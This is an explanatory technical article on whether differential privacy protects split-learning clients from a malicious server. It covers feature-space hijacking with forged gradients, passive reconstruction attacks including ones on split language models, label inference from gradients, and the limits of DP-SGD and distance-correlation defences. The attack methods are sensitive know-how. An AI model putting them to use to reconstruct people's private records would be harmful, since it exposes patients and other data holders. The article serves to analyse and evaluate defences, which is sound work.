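# What differential privacy protects in split learning when the server is malicious

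## Split learning, differential privacy and the two kinds of server

Split learning trains one neural network in two parts. A client, which holds the data, runs the first few layers, and a server with more computing power runs the rest. The two exchange the numbers that pass between their layers, while the raw data stay with the client. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) proposed the method for fields such as health care and finance, where organisations may not pool their records and often lack the machines to train a large network alone. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a growing body of work that uses the method to adapt large language models to a firm's private text without uploading that text to a cloud provider.

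The exchanged numbers still depend on the records, and Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, catalogue attacks that use these numbers to reconstruct private inputs. Some designers therefore add random noise to what the client sends and claim differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much an output can reveal about any one record. Such claims need careful checking because in split learning the server that reads the output also helps compute it.

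### One training step

*Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the simplest version of the protocol with a radiology center that wants to train a network on its scans. The center runs the layers of the client model, f, and the server runs its own layers, s. One training step goes as follows.

1. The client runs a batch of records x through f and obtains the activations z = f(x), one vector for each record.
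2. It sends z to the server together with the labels y, for instance the diagnoses.
3. The server runs z through its own layers, compares the prediction s(z) with y, and computes the loss L, a number that measures the error.
4. Working backwards through s, the server computes how the loss changes with each of its weights and updates them. It then sends the client the gradient g = ∂L/∂z, which records how the loss changes with each activation.
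5. The client carries g back through f by the chain rule, ∂L/∂θ = (∂z/∂θ)ᵀ g, where θ stands for the weights of f, and moves θ a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

The next batch goes through the updated f. Many papers call the activations "smashed data" and the layer where the network divides the "cut layer".

Split learning reproduces ordinary training because the chain rule gives the same result wherever the network is divided. Gupta and Raskar reached 92.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, against 92.45% for the same network trained on a single machine. Each client also does much less computation than in federated learning, where every client trains a copy of the whole network. With 100 clients on CIFAR-10, Vepakomma and colleagues put the computation at about 0.15 trillion operations per client, against 29.4 trillion in federated learning.

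The last step matters most for privacy. The client never sees the server's layers, and nothing in the protocol lets it check that the g it receives and applies came from the agreed loss. Over the whole run, the server accumulates a transcript of everything the client sends, which consists of the labels and the activations for every batch. Each later pass through the data adds new activations for the same records, produced by a slightly different f.

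### Keeping the labels, and adding a second server

Labels can be as sensitive as the inputs. In a medical task, the label may be a patient's disease status. In language-model training, as Liu and colleagues point out, the labels are the input text shifted by one position, so a client that sends them reveals the text.

Gupta and Raskar already described a way to keep the labels at the client, now called U-shaped split learning. The client holds the last layers as well as the first. It sends its activations to the server, which runs the middle layers and returns their output. The client then finishes the forward pass, computes the loss, and sends the server the gradient of that loss with respect to the server's output. The server carries this gradient back through the middle layers and returns the gradient for the client's first layers, as before. This doubles the traffic. The gradient that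 the client sends depends on the labels, so it belongs to the transcript too, and the server still supplies the gradient that changes f.

With several clients, the original protocol has them take turns, so one hospital trains for a while and then passes its client model to the next. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) lets all the clients train at once, in a scheme called splitfed learning. Each client exchanges activations and gradients with a main server, then sends its updated client model to a second machine, the fed server. The fed server averages the models, weighting each by the number of records behind it, and returns the average to every client. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) explains that the averaging needs a separate machine because a single server doing both jobs would hold both halves of the network. A client therefore sends different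 private quantities to the two servers, and *SplitFed* uses a separate noise measure for each.

### What differential privacy bounds

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) uses an example to show why totals over many people do not protect individuals. If a medical database reports how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people other than Mr. X have it, subtracting the second number from the first reveals whether Mr. X has the trait.

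A hospital can limit this by adding random noise to each count. If 412 of its 10,000 patients carry the trait, it might draw −7 from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 10 and publish 405. True counts of 411 and 412 are about equally likely to produce that figure, which is still accurate enough for planning a clinic.

Differential privacy turns "nearly as likely" into an inequality. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

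Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits the ratio of the two probabilities. At ε = 0.5, replacing one patient's record can make any set of outputs at most about 1.65 times as likely, apart from the allowance δ (delta). Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, interprets δ as an upper bound on the chance of a catastrophic failure, such as the whole dataset being released unprotected, and recommends keeping it far below 1 divided by the number of records. He also fixes the size of the dataset, so neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record, a convention that suits split learning. Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy*, mostly define neighbours by adding or removing a record, which gives slightly different guarantees for the same ε. Two published values of ε are comparable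 only if they use the same convention.

How much noise the hospital needs depends on how far one record can move the answer. The sensitivity Δ of a quantity q is the largest distance ‖q(D) − q(D′)‖ over all pairs of neighbours. For a count it is 1, since replacing a patient changes the total by at most one. The Gaussian mechanism publishes q(D) plus normally distributed noise, independent in each coordinate, with standard deviation

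σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For the hospital, with ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, σ comes to 10.6.

The formula is based on the privacy loss, the logarithm of how much likelier an output is under D than under D′. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) shows that under Gaussian noise the loss is normally distributed with mean η = d²/2σ² and variance 2η, where d is the distance between the two true answers. In the hospital's case the mean is about 0.004 and the standard deviation about 0.09, so the loss exceeds 0.5 less than once in ten million draws. If the hospital had misjudged the sensitivity and one record could move the answer by 10, the same noise would give a mean a hundred times larger, and the loss would exceed the hospital's stated ε of 0.5 in nearly half of all draws.

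There is a limit on the formula itself. Its proof covers only ε below 1, and Balle and Wang show that no version of it with σ shrinking in proportion to 1/ε can hold for all larger values, since any Gaussian mechanism needs σ of at least Δ/√(2ε) for δ in the practical range. They replace it with an exact test. The mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

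where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The test works for every ε, and in their experiments it also removed at least a third of the noise variance that the classical formula prescribes.

A differential privacy guarantee holds whatever anyone computes from the output, with any amount of computing power and outside information, as long as the computation does not use the private data again. Vadhan proves this rule, known as post-processing. In split learning, the server can therefore run any decoder on a batch of noised activations without weakening the guarantee for that batch. The rule does not cover the next batch, because the client computes it afresh from its records. That batch is a new release with its own privacy loss. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Das and Mishra, 2024) formally sets out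 adaptive composition, the rule for adding up these losses when each release may depend on earlier ones.

So far the patients have trusted the hospital with their true records, and only the published figure has carried noise. This is central differential privacy. In local differential privacy, each data holder adds noise before sending a message, so they don't need to trust the receiver. The oldest example is randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s that Vadhan describes. Each patient gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone with the trait as from someone without it, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The surveyor knows the rate of false answers and can correct the total for it.

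Local noise reduces accuracy more than central noise. In Vadhan's analysis, the error in an estimated proportion shrinks like 1/n with central noise but only like 1/√n with randomised response, where n is the number of people. For 10,000 patients, the local error is roughly a hundred times larger, ignoring constants. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008) proves that interactive and non-interactive local learning algorithms differ in power. This bears on split learning because the server collects a new message at every step and can respond to each one.

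Like the survey respondent, a client that wants protection from the server must add the noise itself, because noise that the server adds comes too late. Noise on the model's weight updates, as in the widely used training method DP-SGD, can protect people from whoever later sees the trained model, but by itself it doesn't limit what the server can learn from the activations it has already received. The client must also add noise to the activations before sending them. Each record has its own activation vector, with no other records to mask it, so replacing the record may replace the entire vector. The sensitivity is therefore the largest distance between any two activations that f can produce.

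### A reader who changes the function

Security research on split learning distinguishes servers by whether they follow the protocol. An honest-but-curious server, also called semi-honest or passive, follows it but tries to infer private data from what it receives. *LightSplit* (2026), a scheme for compressing activations, assumes a server of this kind that has access only to the compressed activations, the gradients it returns and its own changing weights. A malicious or active server departs from the protocol, for instance by returning forged gradients. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as separate adversaries. Khan and Michalas note that passive attacks are harder to detect, while active ones give the attacker more control.

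Gupta and Raskar's early argument for the safety of split learning covered only a server that guesses the client's weights. They reasoned that the server needed these weights to decode the activations and could not find them, because a fully connected layer with N outputs has N! equivalent orderings. For 4,096 outputs, at one guess per second, the search would take longer than the present age of the universe. But a malicious server does not need to guess the client's function, because it can choose it. Pasquini and colleagues dismiss reliance on hidden weights as "security through obscurity". In their feature-space hijacking attack, the server sends forged gradients that train the client model to produce activations the server can decode.

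Differential privacy does not depend on keeping the weights secret, but its textbook setting assumes that whoever holds the data can determine a function's sensitivity before releasing its output. A trusted holder computes a quantity, adds noise and publishes the result. In Vadhan's version, an analyst chooses the queries and the privacy inequality must hold for every one, but the holder sees each query before answering and can work out its sensitivity on paper. A count, for example, changes by at most one when one person's record changes. In split learning, the client releases the output of a neural network f, and the server that receives this output changes f at every step through the gradient it returns. A sensitivity that the client measured at one step is therefore not guaranteed to hold at the next.

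Vendors may promise more than their mathematics supports, for example that a product makes re-identification impossible. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* partly with such promises in mind.

In split learning, a malicious server can send the client any gradient. This can defeat a stated (ε, δ) guarantee that covers something other than what the server receives, relies on an estimated sensitivity, or omits some training rounds. The server cannot push the privacy loss above a bound that the client enforces itself by scaling activation vectors down to a fixed maximum length before adding noise and counting the privacy loss from every message over the whole run. That bound may still be weak, or enforcing it may substantially reduce accuracy.

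## How a malicious server makes the client's activations readable

In Pasquini and colleagues' feature-space hijacking attack (FSHA), the server abandons the agreed task and sends forged gradients that steer the client model towards producing activations the server can already decode.

The server needs a collection of public records of the same kind as the private ones, such as face photographs if the client trains on faces. *SplitGuard* (2021), which proposes a way to detect hijacking, points out that the server cannot launch the attack without such a collection. The records need no labels, and none of them has to come from the client's own data. The server does not need the architecture or weights of the client model, and it can ignore the training task.

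### Three networks and three losses

In place of its half of the agreed network, the server trains three networks of its own:

- The encoder, Enc, turns a record into a vector of the same size as the client's activations.
- The decoder, Dec, turns such a vector back into a record.
- The discriminator, Disc, takes a vector and estimates the probability that it came from the server's encoder and not from the client.

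Write x for a private record and x′ for a public one. The server trains the encoder and decoder together to lower

‖Dec(Enc(x′)) − x′‖²,

so that the decoder learns to undo the encoder. It trains the discriminator to lower

log(1 − Disc(Enc(x′))) + log Disc(f(x)),

which pushes the discriminator's output towards 1 on the encoder's vectors and towards 0 on the client's. For the client model f, the server sets the loss

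log(1 − Disc(f(x))).

The adversarial loss falls as the discriminator misclassifies the client's activations as the encoder's. The server can compute the loss's gradient with respect to the activations because it holds the discriminator and has received f(x). It sends that gradient to the client, which applies the chain rule to update its own weights.

This arrangement comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another is trained to detect them. Here f is trained to imitate the server's encoder. A more direct loss would be the distance between f(x) and Enc(x) for each private record x, but the server cannot compute Enc(x) without having x.

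### One image through the attack

Suppose the client trains on 32 × 32 images of handwritten digits, one of which is a 7. In the deepest of the four client models that Pasquini and colleagues tested, f turns the image into 256 grids of 4 × 4, or 4,096 numbers. The client sends these numbers to the server and expects in return a gradient that will help classify digits.

The server passes the 4,096 numbers to its discriminator. Early in the run they don't resemble the encoder's output, so suppose the discriminator scores them 0.1. The gradient of the client's loss is then −1/(1 − 0.1), or about −1.11, times the gradient of the discriminator's output. The server returns this vector, which has the same shape as the gradient an honest server would send. The client backpropagates it through f and updates the weights. The next time this 7 passes through f, the discriminator scores it slightly higher,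 perhaps 0.12. Meanwhile, the server has used the client's batch to improve the discriminator and a batch of public digits to improve the encoder and decoder.

This setup phase runs until the discriminator can barely tell the client's activations from the encoder's. In the inference phase, the server only has to apply its decoder to the client's activations to obtain a picture of the 7. The decoder works, even though the server never trained it on anything from the client, because f now maps the client's 7s to where the encoder maps 7s.

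The losses do not guarantee that f maps each digit to where the encoder puts it. They make the two clouds of activations overlap, and an f that put its 7s among the encoder's 1s might also fool the discriminator. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that they match feature spaces and not functions. They keep the encoder small and simple, so that the target space is smooth and f can learn it easily, and in their tests the attack reconstructs the right images. Small errors of this kind may still occur. Xu, Yang and colleagues reran the attack on CIFAR-10 in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* and found fine detail in the reconstructions but shifted colours in some of them. *CausShield* (2026) describes a newer attack, URVFL, which adds a classifier to the discriminator and uses labels to guide the client's model towards the output of a pretrained encoder. With digits, that should steer the client's 7s to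 the encoder's 7s.

### What the server recovered

Pasquini and colleagues gave the client each dataset's training set and gave the server the separate validation set as its public data. The client model was a residual network, a standard design for images, and the encoder had a different architecture. They measured the average squared difference between the private images and their reconstructions.

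The attack needed about 1,000 iterations to accurately reconstruct images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), about 2,000 for Omniglot (1,623 kinds of handwritten character, with few examples of each), and about 3,000 for CelebA (celebrity photographs). Across the four client model depths tested, adding layers mainly slowed the attack and hardly changed the final error. This is evidence against the usual advice that a client should keep more layers to protect its data. The iteration counts may not apply to other clients, because the experiments fixed the client's learning rate at a value that suited the attack, while in the protocol the clients choose it.

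The attack can work even when the public data doesn't closely match the private data. Pasquini and colleagues attacked CelebA using UTKFace, which has a much wider range of ages and ethnicities, and then swapped the two datasets. The mismatch barely affected the reconstruction error. With CelebA as the public set, the server reconstructed infants and greyscale photographs, which CelebA lacks. In a harder test, they attacked 200 classes of natural images with a public set covering only ten of them. The reconstructions lost some detail and their colours changed, but they were still recognisable. On medical images, 900 public pictures of skin lesions were enough to reconstruct images from a private collection of about 10,000.

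They also ran the attack ten times, each time removing a different digit from the public MNIST images. In nine runs, the error on the missing digit was only slightly higher than on the others. Zero was the exception, probably because its shape is hard to build from those of other digits, but the zeros were still legible.

A server can infer a single attribute of each record without reconstructing the record. It replaces the decoder with a one-layer classifier for the attribute and trains both the classifier and the encoder on labelled public data. The forged gradients then move the client's activations into a space where the attribute is easy to infer. In tests on CelebA and UTKFace, the server inferred gender with more than 90% accuracy, in fewer iterations than a full reconstruction takes. On 400 portraits of 40 people, it soon identified every person correctly, but this required labelled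 photographs of the same people. For text, Liu and colleagues say such an attack might target, for example, the author's identity or political leanings. They also note that attribute inference tends to withstand defences better than full reconstruction.

### Why the client does not notice

The client cannot run the whole network, so it relies on the server to report the validation error. A malicious server can report a false figure to hide that the client's network is learning nothing useful. It can also keep asking for more iterations until its reconstructions are good enough.

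Keeping the labels at the client does not prevent the attack. In U-shaped split learning, the client computes the loss itself, so it would see that the loss never fell if the server ignored the task. Pasquini and colleagues avoid this by adding another network on the server. The server feeds the client's activations into this network, sends the output to the client's last layers, and trains the network with the gradient the client returns. The client's loss then falls as usual, but the gradient the server sends to f still comes only from the discriminator.

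The attack also works in splitfed learning, where many clients train at once, because the main server still supplies every gradient. Larger combined batches may even help train the discriminator. Since the server receives each client's activations separately, it can tell which client each reconstructed record came from.

Clients can test the returned gradients for signs of hijacking, as SplitGuard and *SplitOut* (2023) propose, but attackers have adapted. Liu and colleagues describe SIA, an attack in which the server trains the client model on the real task alongside the hijacking objective. In another attack, SplitSpy, the server returns genuine gradients for records that look like tests and forged ones for the rest.

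### A penalty that the server can outweigh

Vepakomma and other early developers of split learning proposed a way to make the activations less revealing. The client adds a penalty to the training loss based on distance correlation, a statistic that is zero when two random quantities are independent and grows as they become more dependent. The full loss is

α₁ · DCOR(x, f(x)) + α₂ · TASK,

where DCOR is the distance correlation between the records and their activations and TASK is the ordinary loss. A larger α₁ should mean more privacy and less accuracy. The client can compute the penalty alone, since it depends only on x and f. The task loss reaches f only as a gradient from the server.

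Pasquini and colleagues tested this defence on MNIST. At α₁ = 100, the hijacking attack worked as before. At 10,000 the attack failed, but the penalty was so heavy that the client model could barely learn anything, including the client's own task. When they multiplied the forged loss by 25, the attack succeeded even at those extreme settings.

The direction in which f moves depends on the balance between the penalty's gradient, multiplied by α₁, and the forged gradient, which the server multiplies by a factor c. Setting c to 25 has the same effect on that balance as dividing α₁ by 25, so a weight of 10,000 acts like a weight of 400. The client could raise α₁ again, but the server chooses c at every step, with no upper limit.

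The client could instead cap the size of the gradients it accepts. Pasquini and colleagues object that this also weakens the signal from an honest server, so the model learns less. Even with a cap, the server chooses the direction of each gradient, and many small steps in one direction can still change f a lot.

The penalty has a second weakness, which would remain even if the server could not change the balance. Activations can have low distance correlation with the input and still reveal it. On CelebA, Pasquini and colleagues trained an encoder and decoder to lower distance correlation and reconstruction error together. The correlation fell as far as it did in a network trained only to minimise it, and the decoder still recovered the photographs accurately. A malicious server can choose such an encoder as the target for f, so the client lowers its own penalty while its activations stay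 readable.

The problem with rescaling applies to any protection that the client adds to the training loss, such as a term that rewards short activation vectors or vectors that differ little between records. Such a term may work well with an honest server, but it doesn't limit the vectors' length or differences when a malicious server sends gradients that counteract it.

The server cannot remove a hard limit on the length of activation vectors by training f. Suppose the client shortens every vector longer than 1 to length 1 before sending it. A server that trains f to produce vectors of length 1,000 will still receive vectors of length 1, because the gradient changes the weights of f, not the code the client runs on f's output.

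### What a server can recover without cheating

A server that follows the protocol can still try to copy the client model. In *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023) built an attack called SDAR with much the same parts as hijacking. Honest training shapes the client model, and the server trains a simulator to imitate it, whereas in hijacking the client model learns to imitate the server's encoder.

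At each step the server does its ordinary share of the training. It then freezes its own layers, s, and trains the simulator, Sim, on a batch of labelled public records (x′, y′) to lower

L(s(Sim(x′)), y′) − λ · log Disc(Sim(x′)).

The first term is the ordinary task loss. It trains the simulator to produce activations that the server's layers can use, and those layers have learned from the client's private data. In the second term, Disc is a discriminator that estimates whether a vector came from the real client. The weight λ is small, 0.02 in the main tests. The server also trains a decoder to undo the simulator and uses another discriminator to check that the images decoded from private activations look real.

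Without the discriminators, the simulator fits the public data too closely and the decoder fails on the client's activations. In a test on CIFAR-10, leaving both discriminators out raised the average squared error from 0.0212 to 0.0607, on pixel values between 0 and 1.

For the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues split a 20-layer residual network at four depths and compared SDAR with two earlier passive attacks. Like SDAR, PCAT trains a stand-in for the client model, but it uses no discriminators. UnSplit uses no public data and alternates between guessing the images and guessing the client's weights. The table gives the average squared error on CIFAR-10 over five runs.

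| Layers at the client, of 20 | SDAR | PCAT | UnSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0084 | 0.0237 | 0.0667 |
| 11 | 0.0118 | 0.0337 | 0.0673 |
| 13 | 0.0140 | 0.0382 | 0.0679 |
| 15 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 | 0.0663 |

UnSplit's images were unrecognisable at every depth. SDAR produced good images even with 15 layers at the client, and FSHA's images from the same network looked only slightly better. When Zhu and colleagues cut the public data to 5% of the size of the client's dataset, SDAR's error rose only to 0.0297. The error was 0.0258 when the simulator's architecture differed from the client's. In U-shaped split learning, SDAR also inferred about 98% of the labels, which the client had not shared.

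One reason a server might risk cheating is that hijacking requires less knowledge. The passive attack, SDAR, needs labelled public data whose classes are among the client's own, so the server has to know the task. Hijacking works with unlabelled records and tolerates unfamiliar classes. Depth also offers some protection against SDAR, whose error grew two and a half times between 9 and 15 layers. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests of hijacking, depth mostly affected how long the attack took.

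A malicious server's biggest advantage over one that follows the protocol is against defences. Zhu and colleagues tested the distance-correlation penalty against SDAR on CIFAR-100, weighting the penalty 0.4 and the task loss 0.6. The attack's error rose from 0.0220 to 0.0414, close to PCAT's error with no defence, while training accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 94.3%. The reconstructions were still recognisable, and Zhu and colleagues reject the penalty as a defence. But it did hamper a server that had to respect it, whereas a malicious server can cancel it by scaling up its own loss.

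Xu and colleagues presented FORA, an attack that lets a passive server work with even fewer assumptions, at CVPR 2024. The server knows neither the architecture of the client's model nor any of the client's private data. It trains a substitute client on public images, using a discriminator and a second measure of how far the substitute's activations are from the real client's. After training ends, the server builds a decoder for the substitute and applies it to the client's activations from the last pass through the data.

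The results are scored by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. With 5,000 public images against CIFAR-10, FORA scored 0.926 at the shallowest of four splits and 0.830 at the next. PCAT scored 0.853 and 0.642, even though it had 5% of the private data. In an unmonitored system, FORA's images were almost as good as those from hijacking. At the deepest split, however, its score fell to 0.030. FORA also depended more on well-matched public data than the face experiments with hijacking suggest. Against CelebA, it scored 0.777 with public images from the same collection and 0.476 with faces from another. The comparison with hijacking is only rough, because the two studies used different networks and measures.

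Hijacking has a drawback for the server too, because it ruins the model that the client wanted. Zhu and colleagues found that the loss on the real task fell much faster under SDAR than under FSHA. *LightSplit* treats passive reconstruction as the main practical threat because a client can detect departures from the protocol. That priority makes sense for a designer who wants to know what a cautious server would try. A differential privacy guarantee against the server is a stronger claim, because it has to hold against the worst gradients a server could send, even if the server doesn't mind being caught after it has the data.

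### Split language models

When the data is text, the server often starts with a good idea of the client model, because firms usually fine-tune a published language model rather than train one from scratch. *Gradient Mirage* (2026) therefore assumes a server that knows the architecture and the published weights but not the client's current ones. Fine-tuning tends to change the weights only a little, so the published copy closely approximates f. The server can search for the words whose activations in that copy best match the ones it has received. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this approach among several reconstruction attacks.

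Liu and colleagues mark the attacks in their survey that were designed for language models or tested on them. The three active reconstruction attacks they list, FSHA, SIA and SplitSpy, are not marked. The attack they single out for language models, BiSR, is passive. It combines the activations that the client sends with the gradients that pass back. Because the labels here are the text itself, the gradients also reveal the text.

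Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, measured how much each source contributes. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, with the first six layers on the client. The attacker only watched the traffic. It used the published weights of those six layers and 32 short public documents to learn a linear map from activations to tokens (words and word fragments). For each position in a private document, it used the map to list up to 32 likely tokens. It then built the text from left to right, keeping the guesses whose activations, recomputed with the published weights, best matched the ones it observed.

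Using only the activations, the attacker recovered 94.20% of the tokens in 256 private documents of 32 tokens each. An attacker who also saw the gradients, and used them to suggest half of the candidate tokens, recovered 97.38%. The share of documents recovered without a single wrong token rose more, from 13.71% to 37.77%.

This difference in counting can also make a weak defence look strong. Politis and Pappas tested secret mixup, in which the client blends each activation with a decoy from earlier training data, giving the true one a weight of 0.75. No version of the attack recovered more than 1.48% of the documents exactly. But the attacker recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens and at least 93.9% of the numbers in the text, such as dates and quantities.

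## Match each noise mechanism to the message it covers

Noise protects the message that carries it and anything others compute from that message alone. A split learning client sends several kinds of message, so a designer can add noise to one, report an ε for it, and leave the rest without noise. *Guarding the Middle* (2026) observes that earlier work on splitfed learning focused on either the client's model or its activations.

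A guarantee against the server has to hold for everything the server receives. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Label Protection in Split Learning*, call a protocol (ε, δ)-transcript differentially private if the privacy inequality holds for all the exchanged messages taken together. The table lists what a client may send and a mechanism that would cover each item. Laplace noise is drawn from a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution, and it can achieve δ = 0.

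| Message | Mechanism that covers it | What stays exposed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, one vector per record at every step | A limit on each vector's length, then Gaussian or Laplace noise, before sending | The input, through a decoder |
| Labels, in the basic protocol | Randomised response, with one draw per record | The label, and in language-model training the text |
| Gradients the client returns when it keeps the labels | Noise on each returned gradient, or gradients computed from a noised label | The label, and sometimes private inputs |
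| Client weights, sent to the fed server or the next client | DP-SGD, or noise on the weights before sending | Traces of single records |
| Metadata: batch size, number of records, batches and epochs | Usually none; the client fixes the values in advance and treats them as public | The size of the dataset, and a way to influence the other messages if the server picks the values |

A cautious client should not rely on the parties that receive its weights being separate from the main server. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* assumes a single server that receives the activations and gradients, averages the clients' models, and knows each client's weights after every local step, except for small adapters the client keeps private. That server receives every message in the table, so the client has to add up the privacy losses of all of them.

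### What DP-SGD covers

DP-SGD is the standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy, and libraries such as TensorFlow Privacy and Opacus implement it. A client applies it to a batch of B records as follows.

1. For each record i, it computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss with respect to the weights of f. In split learning it gets gᵢ by carrying the server's returned vector for that record back through f.
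2. It clips each gradient to length C, replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. It divides by B and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

Replacing one record changes one clipped vector in the sum. The old and new vectors each have norm at most C, so the sum changes by at most 2C. Each step is therefore a Gaussian mechanism with known sensitivity, and adaptive composition bounds the total privacy loss for the run. This bound covers the weights after every step and, by post-processing, anything computed from them without the private data, such as the model's predictions for people outside the dataset.

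DP-SGD's guarantee does not cover the activations. At the next step, the client computes z = f(x) from the current weights and a raw record x. The weights come from a noised sum, but x does not, so z is not just post-processing of that sum, and DP-SGD adds no noise to z.

Suppose the client picks the weights of f before looking at its data and never updates them. The weights then reveal nothing about any record, so their ε is 0. But if f multiplies the pixels of each image by an invertible matrix that the server knows, the server can still recover every image exactly from the output of f.

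With a malicious server, even the guarantee for the weights needs an extra condition. The bound of 2C applies when replacing one record changes only that record's gradient. But the server sees all B activation vectors before it replies, so it can make the vector it returns for every record depend on one chosen record. Replacing that record can then change all B clipped gradients and move their sum by up to 2CB. For a batch of 64, that is 64 times the bound the client used to set its noise. Someone who later obtains only the weights could learn about a record that the server wrote into them. If the activations carried enough noise of their own, the server's replies would depend on the record only through noised vectors, and the client could account for that dependence.

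### A hijacking attack on a client that uses DP-SGD

Gawron and Stubbings (2022) tested this arrangement in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*. In Pasquini and colleagues' attack code, they replaced the client's ordinary optimiser with DPAdamGaussianOptimizer from TensorFlow Privacy, which clips the gradients and adds noise to them before each update. They added noise there because that is standard in neural-network training and because the client controls that step. The client still sent its activations without noise. The server behaved as in the original attack.

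The main tests used MNIST, with 60,000 private images in batches of 64, so 10,000 iterations are roughly ten passes through the data.

| Client's stated ε | Iterations | Server's reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 10,000 | Accurate |
| 100 | 10,000 | Much less error than at ε = 10 |
| 10 | 10,000 | Poor, with the error still falling |
| 10 | 100,000 | Very low error |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | Much higher error than at ε = 10, still falling |

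At ε = 10, the noise slowed the attack but did not stop it. This fits the way hijacking works, since the forged gradients push thousands of records in the same direction. DP-SGD hides what is specific to one record but preserves what many records share, which it must do to train a useful model. Over enough steps, the random noise largely averages out and the shared push remains.

Gawron and Stubbings also ran the attack on Fashion-MNIST after removing a class from the server's public images. When they removed T-shirts and tops, the server still recovered most of the shapes, but fewer details of the logos if the client used noise. They then removed bags, the class least like the others. The server decoded some bags as shoes without noise, while with noise the bags came out blurred but roughly the right shape. Gawron and Stubbings tentatively attributed this to regularisation, because noise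 can keep a network from fitting its data too closely. They stopped at 100,000 iterations and expected that more would sharpen the images.

Gawron and Stubbings' privacy figures need some caution. They give δ = 0 and ε between 1 and 100 for the set-up, but δ = 1/N for the MNIST run at ε = 10, where N is the 60,000 training images. Gaussian noise cannot achieve δ = 0 at any finite ε, so 1/N is the plausible figure, although Vadhan advises keeping δ far below 1/N. The paper reports neither the clipping limit nor the noise per step. This matters for the run at ε = 0.5, where Gawron and Stubbings expected more iterations to reduce the error as they had at ε = 10. That extrapolation is uncertain because extra steps with the same noise would push ε above 0.5, and holding ε at 0.5 would require more noise per step. The result at ε = 10 does not depend on this extrapolation.

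Gawron and Stubbings argue that the noise failed to protect the images because it is meant to stop a model from memorising training data that someone could extract from the finished model. The noise must still allow the client model to learn, and an attacker with a good enough client model can reconstruct the records that pass through it. They conclude that differential privacy is not an effective protection in this setting.

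The first part of this is a fair account of DP-SGD, but the memorisation argument is too broad in suggesting that any noise mild enough to permit learning will let the attack through. In the experiment, the client added noise to its weights but sent the activations, which the attack decodes, without noise. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about adding noise to the activations, which would alter what the decoder receives however well the server had steered f. Khan and Michalas cite the experiment in a passage on adding noise to the client's intermediate output, where a reader could easily take it for a test of that defence.

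*Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests a passive reconstruction attack on a splitfed system that adds noise to both the activations and the model updates. The researchers held the ε for the updates at 5 and lowered the ε for the activations from 5 to 0.1. The images remained exposed until the ε for the activations reached 0.1, when the reconstruction failed. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, fell from 51% to 39%. The comparison shows that stopping this attack depended on the noise added to the activations. Because the server did not hijack the client, the test does not show how much noise an active attack would require.

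### Labels, and the gradients that reveal them

Noise on the activations does not protect labels that the client sends with them in plaintext. The simplest protection for these labels is randomised response. With two classes, flipping each label with probability 1/(e^ε + 1) gives ε-differential privacy for the labels. A flip rate of 10% corresponds to ε of about 2.2, and a rate of 1% to about 4.6.

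In the U-shaped protocol, the labels can still leak through the gradient that the client returns. Liu and Lyu (2022) show in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning* that, for the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the network's final scores is ŷ − y, the predicted probabilities minus the true answer. If the network gives three classes the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the second class is correct, the gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0.3), and its only negative entry marks the label. One layer further back, the gradient is this vector multiplied by a matrix of weights. Its signs no longer reveal the label, but records of the same class still tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions.

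Their attacker collects these gradients, scales them to the same length and groups them with K-means, a standard clustering method. It then uses one labelled example of each class to match the groups to labels. The attacker follows the protocol and does not need to know the label holder's layers. With the cut near the output, it recovered every training label on all six image datasets they tried. With the cut directly behind the input layer, it recovered 99.9% of labels on MNIST, 96.4% on a set of cancer images, 74.5% on CIFAR-10 and 22.1% on CIFAR-100, where random guessing would get about 1%.

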